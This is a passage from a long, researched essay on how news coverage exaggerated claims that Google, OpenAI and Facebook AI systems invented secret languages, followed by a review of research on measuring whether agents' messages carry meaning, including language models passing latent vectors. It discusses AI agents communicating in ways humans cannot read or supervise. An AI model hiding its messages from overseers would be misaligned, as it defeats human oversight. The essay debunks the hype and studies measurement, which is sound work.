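TechCrunch, a technology news site, called the interlingua a "secret internal language". An extract survives in *Google's AI Translation Tool Creates Its Own Secret Language*, a post on Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers. TechCrunch asked whether the computer had "developed its own internal language" to represent concepts, and answered that Google's experts "think that it has". The experts had claimed that vectors for sentences with the same meaning lay close together. "Internal language" suggests much more than that, because people expect a language to have words, rules and users.

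Other writers repeated the claim within a day or two, and they tended to drop their hedges from the headline first. Bayle wrote on 23 November that the tool "appears to have created" a secret language and used "may have" in a caption, but the headline has no hedge. HotHardware, by contrast, wrote that Google's AI had "sort of, kind of" created one. On 9 December, ArtsJournal's *Google Translate has invented its own language* (2016) linked to an article with a quotation in which the system only "seems" to have done so. National University's *Google's AI Translation Tool Seems to Have Invented Its Own Secret Internal Language* has the hedge in its title but not in its first sentence, and it later predicts a future in which programs begin "thinking for themselves".

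The British edition of Wired was more careful with the word "language", which it put in quotation marks in *Google's AI just created its own universal 'language'* (Burgess, 2016), but less careful with "universal". That word probably came from the paper's abstract, where it described something the analyses hinted at, and the tidy map covered only three languages.

Some writers also suggested that the system had acted on its own initiative. Gil Fewster wrote in an essay on the programming site freeCodeCamp that Google Translate had invented a language to translate more effectively and that "nobody told it to". In February 2017, the World Economic Forum said that the system had created something "with no human direction".

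This is true only in a narrow sense. The training objective didn't include an interlingua, and nobody designed one. But Google's engineers chose to send every language through the same encoder and decoder, which pushes a model towards shared representations. Schuster and colleagues explained in the blog post that the need to translate between several languages "forces the system to better use its modeling power". The World Economic Forum quoted the post at length but left that sentence out.

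Several Slashdot commenters were more accurate than the headline they were responding to. One pointed out that learning internal representations is what neural networks do. Another argued that Google's result was more than a dictionary lookup, but conceded that "secret language" was perhaps a stretch.

### OpenAI's agents in March 2017

OpenAI announced on 16 March 2017 that its agents had developed their own language. The same day, WIRED profiled Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, under the headline "It Begins: Bots Are Learning to Chat in Their Own Language". Unlike Google's model, these agents did send each other symbols they had learned to use, so the headline had a sound basis, although "It Begins" sounds ominous.

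Inverse's *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language* described the experiment in some detail and explained that the English words in the videos stood for arbitrary symbols. But it also said the agents could form a language "without instruction, whenever they need to", which plays down how much the team had adjusted the training. It misreported one of those adjustments, saying that agents were penalized for reusing a word, when the team had rewarded them for reusing popular ones.

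Four months before the Facebook headlines, OpenAI also wrote that people would find it hard to interpret such languages as they grew more complex. It treated this as an ordinary research problem, and its next project was to have the agents talk with English-speaking agents so that translation into English would become automatic.

### Facebook's phrase and the first reports

The paper on the negotiation bots reports only that updating both agents led to divergence from human language. Facebook repeated this in its blog post of 14 June 2017, but added "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". This described the agents as creating a language for a purpose, rather than just losing their English. Facebook offered no evidence for the stronger claim, which was already in its post for the press to repeat.

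Facebook used the phrase to explain why the team had kept one of the two models fixed. Elsewhere in the post, it said it had also trained the bot on humanlike text "to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language". Anyone who read the post on the first day could therefore learn that the researchers had noticed the drift, changed the training and carried on.

Facebook also described the rest of the work generously. It wrote in the post that the bots "think intelligently about what to say" and that the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome", but in the paper's tests the strongest bot often failed to reach a deal with people.

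Adrienne LaFrance noticed Facebook's phrase "own language" almost at once and wrote about it in the first of her two articles for The Atlantic. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017), posted on 16 June, quotes that article, which called the phrase "a buried line" that offered "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". The article also described the language as "non-human", which is harder to justify because the bots were still using English words, many of them in recognisable phrases.

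Early coverage was more delighted than fearful. The Poetry Foundation's writer thought the potential for poetry could be great. ArtsJournal's *Wow* highlighted LaFrance's remark that anyone not filled with "wonder and awe" should watch Blade Runner. Its headline added that the bots had invented their language "within no time", though Mike Lewis later spoke of thousands of conversations. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) carried the same story, but its headline mentioned only one chatbot and omitted its conversation partner.

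In a follow-up of 20 June, reprinted by Nextgov, LaFrance wrote that many readers had reacted with "trepidatious wonder", and asked whether machines making up a language isn't "actually terrifying". The article also contained most of what readers needed to be sceptical, including the garbled exchange, LaFrance's comment that it appeared to be nonsense, and the linguist Mark Liberman's doubts. An article on The Next Web dated one day earlier has the same 12 turns of the exchange, but the site later edited it, so the date doesn't show which outlet printed them first.

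### What Fast Company added

On 14 July, Mark Wilson wrote about the bots for Co.Design, the design section of the business magazine Fast Company. MetaFilter's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017) preserves the headline, which presented one abandoned training run at Facebook as a general trend that might need to be stopped.

Wilson had interviewed Lewis and his colleague Dhruv Batra, and most of the quotations in later reports come from his article. But he also credited the bots with abilities that nobody had measured. In a long extract reproduced by Snopes, he suggests that the garbled exchange came from what might be "the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet", which had evolved to get the best deal faster and more efficiently than a person could. The researchers had published no scores for the run in which both bots learned. The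 idea of an efficient machine shorthand seems to have entered the story here, and it has outlasted the shutdown claim.

According to the same extract, the researchers realised that "they'd made a mistake in programming". Leaving good English out of the reward was arguably a mistake, since it led to text the team didn't want, but the program had worked as written.

Wilson made a plainer technical error in reporting that researchers call this kind of competition between programs a "generative adversarial network". In such a network, one part produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each part learns from the other's successes. Facebook's bots negotiated over items by exchanging messages, and neither judged whether the other's text was genuine.

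The error made little difference to the story, but it helps show where later writers got their information. Gizmodo repeated it at the end of July in an article meant to correct the record, which suggests the writer relied on Fast Company for the technical description. In October, KAUST (2017), a Saudi university, asked its computer scientist Xiangliang Zhang about the case. Zhang also mentioned generative adversarial networks as a way to simulate chatbot conversations, though this may have been a general remark rather than a repetition of the mistake. Zhang mainly suggested that the dialogue could be the faulty output of two badly trained machines, a possibility that most of the July coverage ignored.

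Wilson wrote that researchers had observed such drift "again, and again, and again", but did not say that they were all at Facebook. Two days after Wilson's article appeared, Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) attributed all these observations to the company, which made one set of early experiments look like a recurring behavior of Facebook's AI.

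Several of the comments underneath joked about dangerous computers from science fiction, such as Colossus, HAL and Skynet. But one reader wondered whether the bots were just breaking down into gibberish, and asked, "Is there any evidence they are able to convey concepts with this new language?" Few journalists who covered the story over the next three weeks asked that question.

### From a change in training to a shutdown

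Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart*, one of the articles correcting the reports, quotes a headline from the technology site BGR that describes the engineers as panicking. Articles published over the previous seven weeks show how the account of what Facebook did to its experiment developed into that version.

| Date in 2017 | Where it appeared | What Facebook did |
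|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Facebook | Kept the second model fixed so that the text stayed close to English |
| 20 June | The Atlantic, reprinted by Nextgov | "had to tweak their model" |
| 14 July | Fast Company, quoted on MetaFilter | "Then they stopped it." |
| 28 July | IFLScience | "the plug was pulled before it could get any further" |
| By 1 August | BGR, quoted by Quartz | "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" |

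Fast Company's "stopped it" can mean that the researchers stopped the bots from drifting, which is true, or that they shut the bots down. When BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, asked about this, Wilson replied that the system "was reprogrammed to speak in English", that this probably meant shutting it down for a moment, and that "literalism is difficult" here. Wilson's article did explain that Facebook had chosen to require plain English. Writers who took the phrase to mean a shutdown and left out this explanation supplied their own reasons for it.

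IFLScience wrote that the researchers stopped the AI because it had turned out to be "so good at its job". By the researchers' own account, they gave up the early runs because the bots were bad at talking to people, the part of the job the team cared about. SlashGear's *Facebook's AIs Made Their Own Language, But Researchers Killed It* reported as fact that the strange sentences gave the bots "speedier understanding". Futurism's headline, *Facebook’s Language-Creating AI Bots Are Now Required to Negotiate in English*, was striking but still described what the team had actually changed.

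At the end of the month the story spread through general news outlets. BOOM lists an International Business Times headline, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?", and a Forbes headline with the phrase "creepy preview of our potential future". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

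The Sun also quoted a professor, the British roboticist Kevin Warwick, and IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeats his comments. Warwick said that anyone who thought this was not dangerous had "got their head in the sand". He argued that nobody knew what the bots were telling each other, and that a similar exchange between military robots "could be lethal". He was talking about hypothetical armed machines, and it is reasonable to worry that people can't supervise messages they can't read. A researcher quoted by Fast Company had expressed a milder form of that worry. But next to a headline about a shutdown, Warwick's comment makes it sound as if Facebook had narrowly avoided such a danger.

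The Independent reported that Facebook had "abandoned an experiment", which is close to the truth, but its headline described the robots as "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". The article also claimed that the bots kept "stressing their own name", although neither name occurs in any of the messages. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) credited the Independent on 1 August but made a stronger claim. The Independent had written that the programs "appeared to be" chatting in a language only they understood, whereas TheBlaze stated that they had created one and begun to speak it.

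The Independent also linked the Facebook story to Google's. It said Google had revealed "earlier in 2017" that Translate had created its own language, that the system translated things into and out of this language, and that the company "was happy with that development and allowed it to continue". The date is wrong, since Google's announcement came in November 2016. The comparison is a more serious error, because it treats the vectors inside one translation model as equivalent to text that two bots exchanged, and it implies that Google and Facebook had faced the same decision and made different choices. The article then cited OpenAI's agents as a third case.

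Other outlets made the same connection. *Facebook kills bots after they create their own language* (Cafolla, 2017), published in the magazine Dazed on 2 August, said that Google had had "similar developments". Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* presented it as ironic that Google's translation system had reportedly developed an interlingua. A reader who saw all of this in one week would have seen a pattern in three unrelated results. The earlier exaggeration about Google now served as support for the new one about Facebook.

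### Musk, Zuckerberg and a wrong date

On 15 July, the day after Fast Company's article, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". According to BOOM, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked about Musk's warning during a live broadcast on 24 July and called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". BOOM reports that the shutdown headlines multiplied less than a week later.

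Some reports combined the two stories. HotHardware's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate* ends with the quarrel, and Musk's remarks come last. IANS, an Indian news agency, wrongly reported that the incident with the bots happened just days after the two men clashed. Facebook had described the abandoned runs on 14 June, almost six weeks before Musk's reply. The false order made it look as though Facebook's own laboratory had quickly proved Zuckerberg wrong.

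BOOM traced how that version reached Indian readers. Inquisitr published a story on 29 July that used parts of the Fast Company dialogue to evoke Skynet. Tech Times linked to it on 30 July, IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian outlets that covered the story took it from IANS. Their readers were four or five steps removed from anyone who had spoken to the researchers.

### The corrections

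Batra responded on 31 July with a post that called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He complained that the reports didn't distinguish between changing the parameters of an experiment and unplugging an AI. Facebook itself was slower to react. BOOM noted that the company had issued no statement to quell the reports and that Batra had not answered BOOM's questions.

Lewis gave Snopes the fullest denial: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He said the bots in some experiments weren't using English words as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques. He added that, by the headlines' standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine.

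The researchers stopped some runs but did not end the project, and Lewis and a colleague published another paper on the same negotiation game later that year. There is no evidence that the researchers acted out of fear. Lewis and Batra had an obvious interest in denying it, but their account matches Facebook's blog post, which explained the change in training weeks before anyone had accused the company of panicking.

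Journalists who tried to correct the story often introduced new errors. Quartz reported that the bots used strings such as "iii" to mean "want" or "orange", but nobody at Facebook had offered that translation, and the game did not include oranges. The Register wrote that the team had found and fixed "a software bug", which went further than Fast Company's "mistake in programming". Gizmodo described the story's growth as a game of "content telephone", then assured readers that the conversation was understandable once somebody explained the shorthand, though the only explanation it had was Batra's invented example about saying "the" five times.

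Other articles rejected the alarming version of the story but repeated parts of it. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) opens by reporting that the bots "have been shut down" after they started talking in their own language. Its technology commentator, Gregg Stebben, said this was because the bots had failed to negotiate, although a Facebook spokesperson had told The Atlantic in June that such conversations sometimes ended in a deal. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* answered yes and concluded that the AI had been "too dumb". Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017) called the shutdown reports false but still described the bots as chanting in a language that "they each understood".

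The BBC's Chris Baraniuk was more careful. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) quotes him as saying that the networks were trying to modify human language for more successful interactions, and that "whether their approach worked or not was another matter". Nobody had shown that the networks had this aim. But Baraniuk left open whether the bots had communicated at all, while most of the other corrections assumed they had.

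The Register also asked Ryan Lowe, then an intern at OpenAI, who later co-wrote the paper on how to measure communication between agents. Lowe called such behaviour "a very general phenomenon" and said it was often more efficient for agents to speak in something like Morse code. That was a fair summary of experiments like OpenAI's, and it was reassuring to anyone worried that machines were taking over. It didn't establish that Facebook's bots had done the same thing, but a reader could easily have thought it did. In this way the corrections removed the panic but strengthened the belief that the bots had invented a language.

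### Explanations for the spread

The best-documented reason the story spread so far is that writers copied from each other's articles. BOOM traced the story from Inquisitr to the Indian press, TheBlaze credited the Independent, and articles repeated the same reference to an adversarial network. This evidence doesn't explain why so many editors thought the story was worth copying.

Batra's word "clickbaity" implies that the reports spread because outlets wanted traffic. Natale (2018), in *If software is narrative*, an academic article mostly about the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, gives three causes: an unclear press release, misunderstanding of the technology and the media's eagerness for a sensation. All three are plausible, since Facebook's blog post used the word "language" loosely and the errors above show that journalists misunderstood the system. But Natale mentions the case only as an opening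 example and offers no data on how much each cause mattered. Natale also repeats part of the exaggeration, writing that Facebook issued a correction saying it had shut off the project because the bots needed to talk to people. Lewis had told Snopes that the project had not shut down.

Natale argues more broadly that software is opaque, which leaves people free to explain it with stories they already know. The many references to Skynet and Frankenstein fit that idea, but almost any frightening report about a computer would too, which makes the idea hard to test on this case.

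Oscar Schwartz blamed the media more generally in a 2018 Guardian article. getAbstract's *The Discourse Is Unhinged* summarises his argument that journalists tend to paint end-of-the-world scenarios instead of reporting incremental progress, and that the resulting inflated expectations and fears may hurt AI research. The headlines of late July 2017 fit his description well, but they don't show that such scenarios are typical of AI coverage.

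The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* covers eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and reports that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and describes the coverage as generally positive. If that is right, the panic of July 2017 was unusual, and writers more typically erred as they did in the Google story, by passing on a company's good news and making it sound better.

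The Reuters Institute's study also fits a complaint that Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, made to The Register. Lipton partly blamed corporate laboratories that were "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs" through articles that looked like journalism but were uncritical of the work. Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its advances in AI. The wording of the coverage partly supports Lipton, because Facebook and OpenAI both wrote, before any reporter did, that their agents had developed a language. But no company wrote that engineers had panicked. The study also doesn't mention the "secret language" story, so it can't show that promotion caused it.

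Snopes thought it was "probably not a coincidence" that Musk's warning and the chatbot story were both among the top-trending news of July. Musk's speech can't have prompted Fast Company's article, which was published with its worried headline before he spoke. It could have influenced the shutdown stories, which came after the quarrel, and several of them mention it. But much of the coverage doesn't mention the quarrel, and Fast Company's article already contained the odd dialogue and the line about stopping it.

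OpenAI's announcement in March is a rough comparison. It had better evidence for an invented language and at least one ominous headline, but the Facebook story was the one fact-checkers were still dealing with years later. It had several things OpenAI's lacked, including an eerie transcript in English words, engineers who had stepped in, a household name and a public quarrel between two billionaires. Any of these could have made the difference. Separating their effects would require daily counts of articles and shares, or testimony from the editors who ran the story, and none of the explanations offered so far rests on such evidence.

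### Repeats after 2017

The shutdown version was still circulating four years later. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) responded to recent social media posts that had drawn hundreds of interactions. Many of the posts included pictures of scary-looking robots.

Built In's undated article *Why Facebook Shut Down Its AI* says that Facebook shut down its AI system amid "increasing concerns" among its own teams about how the bots were communicating. It also presents Facebook as a company that had turned against the trend towards AI. The article mentions the end of Galactica, a science model that the company withdrew from public use in November 2022, so the page was written or updated after that date.

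There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. Several of the original stories are still online under their old headlines. The IBTimes UK copy has a 2025 copyright line and no correction. The Independent amended its text to stress that nobody had acted out of fear, and the page now carries a note that the article dates from 2017, but the headline still refers to the robots being shut down. In a February 2026 article on the Moltbook affair, Kahn brought up the shutdown story to dismiss it. People evidently still remembered it, but that doesn't show that news outlets were still reporting it as fact.

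## Agents whose messages looked meaningful but were ignored

Ryan Lowe told The Register in 2017 that agents very generally develop codes of their own. He later led a study of how easily such codes can mislead researchers. Lowe and his colleagues, including Yann Dauphin, a co-author of Facebook's negotiation paper, trained pairs of agents whose symbols predicted what the sender would do next. The symbols looked like a code, but in most games the receiving agent would have acted the same way whichever symbol it got.

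### Payoff tables and free symbols

The agents played games in which a table listed what each earned for every combination of actions. In a standard example, Battle of the Sexes, the agents earn 2 and 1 points if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to a fight, and nothing if they choose differently. Before acting, one agent, picked at random, sent a symbol. The other saw it and sent one back, and then both acted at the same time. Agents lost no points for sending symbols, which had no preset meaning. In the smallest games, each agent had two actions and four symbols. In the larger ones, it had four actions and six symbols, or eight actions and ten symbols.

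Both agents see the whole table, including each other's payoffs, so a message can add only a hint about what the sender will do. That hint can still be useful, because an agent whose partner is heading for the opera should go there too.

When the researchers used the same payoff table in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In Battle of the Sexes they averaged 1.5 points, the score two agents earn by always making matching choices. They could learn their partner's habits from experience, so they had no need for symbols. The researchers therefore filled the table with new random payoffs each round, which made the partner harder to predict and gave the agents more reason to talk.

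### Defining signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues give formal versions of their two conditions for communication. They call the sender's condition positive signalling, and it holds if at least one of these is true:

p(m, o) ≠ p(m) p(o) or p(m, a) ≠ p(m) p(a)

Here m, o and a are the agent's messages, observations and actions over a game, and p(m, o) is the probability of a given message and observation occurring together. If messages and observations were unrelated, p(m, o) would equal the product of their separate probabilities.

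The receiver's condition, positive listening, holds if the other agent can send at least one message m for which

‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action. The 0 is a blank message, and the double bars measure how far apart the resulting courses of play are. The agent is listening if some message makes it behave differently than a blank one would.

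As Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, almost any pair of trained networks will show slight signalling and listening, so it is more useful to measure how strong each one is. They reviewed the measures other researchers were using and found that most captured signalling and only one had been designed for listening.

Their main measure of signalling was speaker consistency, which *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had used in a version scaled from 0 to 1:

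SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) p(m))]

In this formula, a is one of the sender's actions, m is one of its symbols, p(a) is the share of rounds with that action, p(m) is the share with that symbol, and p(a, m) is the share with both. The two Σ signs mean adding up the results for every combination of action and symbol. If symbols and actions are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0.

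The total is the mutual information between symbol and action, which is how much seeing the symbol reduces uncertainty about the action. Lowe and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a sender takes actions A and B 50 times each over 100 rounds. It sends X before 40 of the A's and Y before the other 10. For the B's, it sends Y before 40 and X before 10. Each of the two common pairs contributes 0.4 × log(0.4 ÷ 0.25), or 0.188, and each of the two rare pairs contributes 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.25), or −0.092. The mutual information between message and action is the sum of all four, about 0.19 nats. If the sender always sent X before A and Y before B, it would be 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats.

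### The same result with scrambled messages

With random payoffs and two actions, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for symbols chosen at random. The score was close to that of the example in which the symbol matches the action 80% of the time. A chart of one pair's behaviour also showed an agent clearly signalling its next action. Someone who saw only these results would probably have reported that the agents had learned to announce their plans.

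Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents in the same way, but gave each receiver a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent, so no information could pass between them. Speaker consistency, still calculated from the symbols the senders had produced, was 0.198.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
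| Receiver gets random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training for choosing symbols | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for symbols and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The differences between the top two rows are within the margin of error. The agents' earnings barely changed either. In the games with two actions, they averaged 1.43 points with ordinary messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

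The bottom two rows suggest the cause. Each agent was a single network whose shared inner layers fed two outputs, one for actions and one for symbols. To choose well, the network has to turn the payoff table into internal numbers that differ depending on whether A or B is better. The symbol output receives those same numbers, so it tends to produce different symbols in the two cases even without being trained to.

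A toy version has one internal number, which is +1 when the agent will choose A and −1 when it will choose B. The symbol output multiplies this number by 0.5 to get a score for X and by −0.3 to get a score for Y, with both weights picked at random. After the scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, the agent sends X 69% of the time before A and 31% before B. Its symbols predict its actions, although it has learned nothing about communicating.

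If this explanation is right, the relationship should remain when the symbol output gets no training and disappear when a separate network produces the symbols. In the games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.171 with the untrained output and 0.028 with separate networks. In the games with four actions, however, it was still 0.124 with separate networks, which the explanation doesn't account for.

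A receiver could in principle have used these accidental hints. To find out why it didn't, the researchers trained small additional networks to predict an agent's action, with and without its message. The message hardly improved the predictions, because the payoff table already contained most of that information.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

The scrambling experiment shows that symbols can match actions even when no receiver can benefit from them. It doesn't directly show that receivers ignored the real symbols in the ordinary runs. For that, Lowe and colleagues used a measure they call the causal influence of communication.

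For a given payoff table, the test changes only the symbol the receiver gets and records the probability of each of the receiver's actions after every possible symbol. It then applies the same mutual information formula, with *a* now standing for the receiver's action and each symbol weighted by how likely the sender is to send it for that table. The final score is the average over 1,000 tables. If a receiver chooses A with 70% probability after every symbol, the measured influence is zero.

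It matters that they do the calculation separately for each table. The older measure of listening, instantaneous coordination, pools all the rounds to calculate how strongly one agent's symbols are related to the other's actions. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will choose A" is sometimes A and sometimes B. Over many rounds, each announcement precedes both replies about equally often, so the pooled measure is near zero even though the receiver relies completely on the messages.

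Because of the weighting, if a sender always used the same symbol for a given table, the formula would give zero for that table, even if another symbol would have changed the receiver's choice.

| Actions per agent | Lowest possible influence | Average influence | Games within 2% of the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

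The influence score of 1.408 is close to the published minimum of 1.386 for the smallest games, although it looks large next to a speaker consistency of 0.202. Mutual information should be zero when the symbol makes no difference, and the procedure printed in the paper would give zero. But 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of possible symbols, and the other two minimums are the logarithms of 6 and 10. The published scores evidently include this extra amount, so 1.386 means no influence in the smallest games.

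If the extra amount is simply added to the real influence, the real influence in the smallest games averaged about 0.022 nats, or 3% of the most that a symbol could have on a choice between two actions. In about a tenth of those games, changing the symbol affected the receivers' choice at least slightly, so they did not ignore every message. In the largest games, the symbols had almost no influence.

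Inspecting the network's weights would not have revealed that the receivers ignored the messages, because the weights they applied to incoming symbols were about as large as those they applied to the payoffs. Weights of zero would prove that messages can't affect an agent's behavior, but an agent can also ignore messages when the weights are large.

### How far the result reaches

The games were very simple, and the influence measure covers only a receiver's next action, so it would miss a message that changed behaviour several steps later. Lowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that remembered the previous five rounds and found the same pattern: speaker consistency was 0.169 with ordinary messages, 0.195 with scrambled ones and 0.016 with separate networks. They suspect that the problem could occur wherever actions and messages share inner layers, which is a common design,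 but they don't claim that it occurs often.

Agents could also do without messages more easily in this game than in Task & Talk, where the questioner could learn about the object only from messages.

Agents have ignored messages in other experiments too. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a negotiation game in which agents could send symbols and also make formal proposals for dividing the goods. Agents trained to maximize their own score coordinated only through the proposals, while those trained to maximize the pair's combined score learned to use the symbols. In other cases, agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what the messages contained.

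Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why agents can get stuck in this state. The receiver does best to ignore random symbols, and while it ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. When the task has a single best action without messages, a slight accidental pattern in the symbols does not get communication started, because such a weak hint is not worth following. The researchers addressed this by rewarding senders for using different symbols in different situations and receivers for reacting differently to different symbols.

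They also warn that neither signalling nor listening is useful in itself. A sender can reveal many facts that are irrelevant to the task, and most ways of reacting to a symbol lower the score. Agents can therefore do a lot of both and still perform worse than they would without messages.

### Later refinements and criticisms

To deal with delayed effects, Eccles and colleagues extended causal influence to all the messages an agent has received so far:

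influence = H(action | history without messages) − H(action | history with messages)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the receiver's action when everything else it has seen and done is already known.

Messages can have little influence on average even if a few of them matter a great deal. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents had above-average influence on their partners in fewer than 10% of time steps, because listeners attended to messages only when doing so helped them.

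Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, call this definition of listening a relatively weak requirement. An agent that reacts the same way to every non-blank symbol meets it, because the agent acts differently when the message is blank. Cope and Schoots propose counting how many alternative symbols would have led to a different action. The count would be one for this agent, since only the blank would change its action, and high for an agent using a rich code.

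*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied language models that pass each other internal vectors instead of text. One model worked on a problem and sent its vectors to another, which gave the answer. The researchers compared this with sending nothing and with sending vectors the first model had produced for a different problem. Vectors from a different problem kept the form of a message but lacked the relevant content.

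On competition mathematics, messages raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33 points, so more than half of the benefit did not depend on the message being about the right problem. On arithmetic word problems, messages about the right problem lowered accuracy by 1 point and messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.17, so the right content made a difference of 5.17 points. The mathematics test used only 60 problems, and for a larger model the benefit of the right content (1.88 points) was too small to distinguish from chance.

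Zhang and Emu also let the receiving model write its own message using the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, the small model did about as well with its own message as with its partner's. The receiver may therefore be able to work out even useful content alone, much as Lowe's agents could have predicted each other from the payoff table.

Language models don't generally ignore messages. In Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small models played repeated games with payoff tables like Lowe's. Without messages, they switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time. This fell to 18.9% when they could exchange a sentence before acting. The wording also had some effect, since the influence of stressing mutual benefit rather than self-interest depended on the partner's last action.

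Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, limited agents' messages to ten numbers. For each combination of model, game and assigned personality, they tested whether a model's action was related to the most frequent number in the message it had received. They found a significant relationship in 21 of 60 combinations when models had written the messages, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from a random generator.

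The researchers also found a relationship between message and action in 23 of 57 combinations when the models were only told to output random numbers. Such a relationship is therefore poor evidence of an intention to communicate, and the researchers do not claim that the models shared a code. This test was also not an intervention like Lowe's. The second model wrote its numbers after seeing the first model's, so its numbers could be related to the first model's action simply because both followed from the first model's message.

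Statistical tests can fail much more badly when researchers apply them to agents that are still learning. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) examined transfer entropy, a measure related to mutual information. Transfer entropy is how much one agent's past actions help to predict a second agent's next action, beyond what can be predicted from the second agent's own past actions. To judge whether a value is significant, researchers usually shuffle one agent's record many times and check whether the real value stands out from the shuffled results.

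Papadopoulos and Psannis applied this test to pairs of agents from separate runs, which had never interacted. It should have flagged about 5% of the pairs by chance, but it flagged 100% in one game and 99.95% in another. All the agents acted mostly at random at first and gradually became more settled, so their records changed over the same period. Shuffling removed that trend, which made the real records look related by comparison.

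Shuffling only within short blocks of training time, which preserves the trend, reduced the false alarm rate to 5.25% and 5.50%. Leaving out the early, more random part of training worked in one game (3.05%) but not in the other (11.8%). With four learning agents instead of one, the rate stayed too high under every remedy the researchers tried, and the block method gave 9.8%.

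## Tests that would have settled the Facebook question

Facebook's researchers had both bots and could make them play as many games as they liked, so they could have tested the garbled text much as Lowe and colleagues later tested their agents' symbols. A thousand games with known item values could have shown whether the text was a code, which a single transcript can't do.

The missing study would first repeat the joint training. Lewis and colleagues released their code and data, so a researcher could start with the same kind of bot, trained to imitate human dialogues, and let reinforcement learning update both bots in a pair. Training depends heavily on chance, so the study would need a dozen or more pairs. Half of them would also get regular imitation updates on human dialogues, because Lewis and colleagues don't state whether the abandoned runs included these.

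Once some pairs had begun to produce garbled text, the researcher would stop training, because statistical tests can give badly wrong results while agents are still changing. Each pair would then play perhaps 1,000 new games. For each game, the researcher would save the pool of items, both bots' private values, every message and the division each bot entered at the end.

### Agreement compared with chance

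Suppose the pool is two books, a hat and three balls. Alice can get zero to two books, zero or one hat, and zero to three balls, and Bob gets the rest, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible divisions. If each bot picked one at random, their choices would match in 1 game out of 24 on average, producing about 42 deals in 1,000 games. The Facebook spokesperson's remark that garbled conversations "sometimes" ended in a deal would therefore be true even of bots that chose at random.

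Bots with habits would match more often. If each independently entered the same favourite division half the time and spread its other choices evenly over the remaining 23, they would agree in about 26% of games:

0.5² + 23 × (0.5 ÷ 23)² = 0.26

A researcher can measure how often the bots' entries would agree without a shared conversation by comparing Alice's entry in one game with Bob's entry in a different game with the same pool. If the entries agree in 90% of real games but only 26% of these mismatched pairs, something in the conversation is making them agree.

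A fixed convention, such as Alice always getting the balls, would produce 100% agreement in both comparisons. High agreement is therefore poor evidence of a code unless the mismatched rate is much lower.

Even then, the bots might be using the text only as a shared coin toss. Both bots read the whole conversation before they enter a division. Suppose they both enter one division when Alice's first line contains "zero" and another when it contains "a ball", and Alice picks between the two lines at random. They would agree in every real game and in half of the mismatched ones, yet no one could learn from Alice's words what Alice wanted.

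### The joint score

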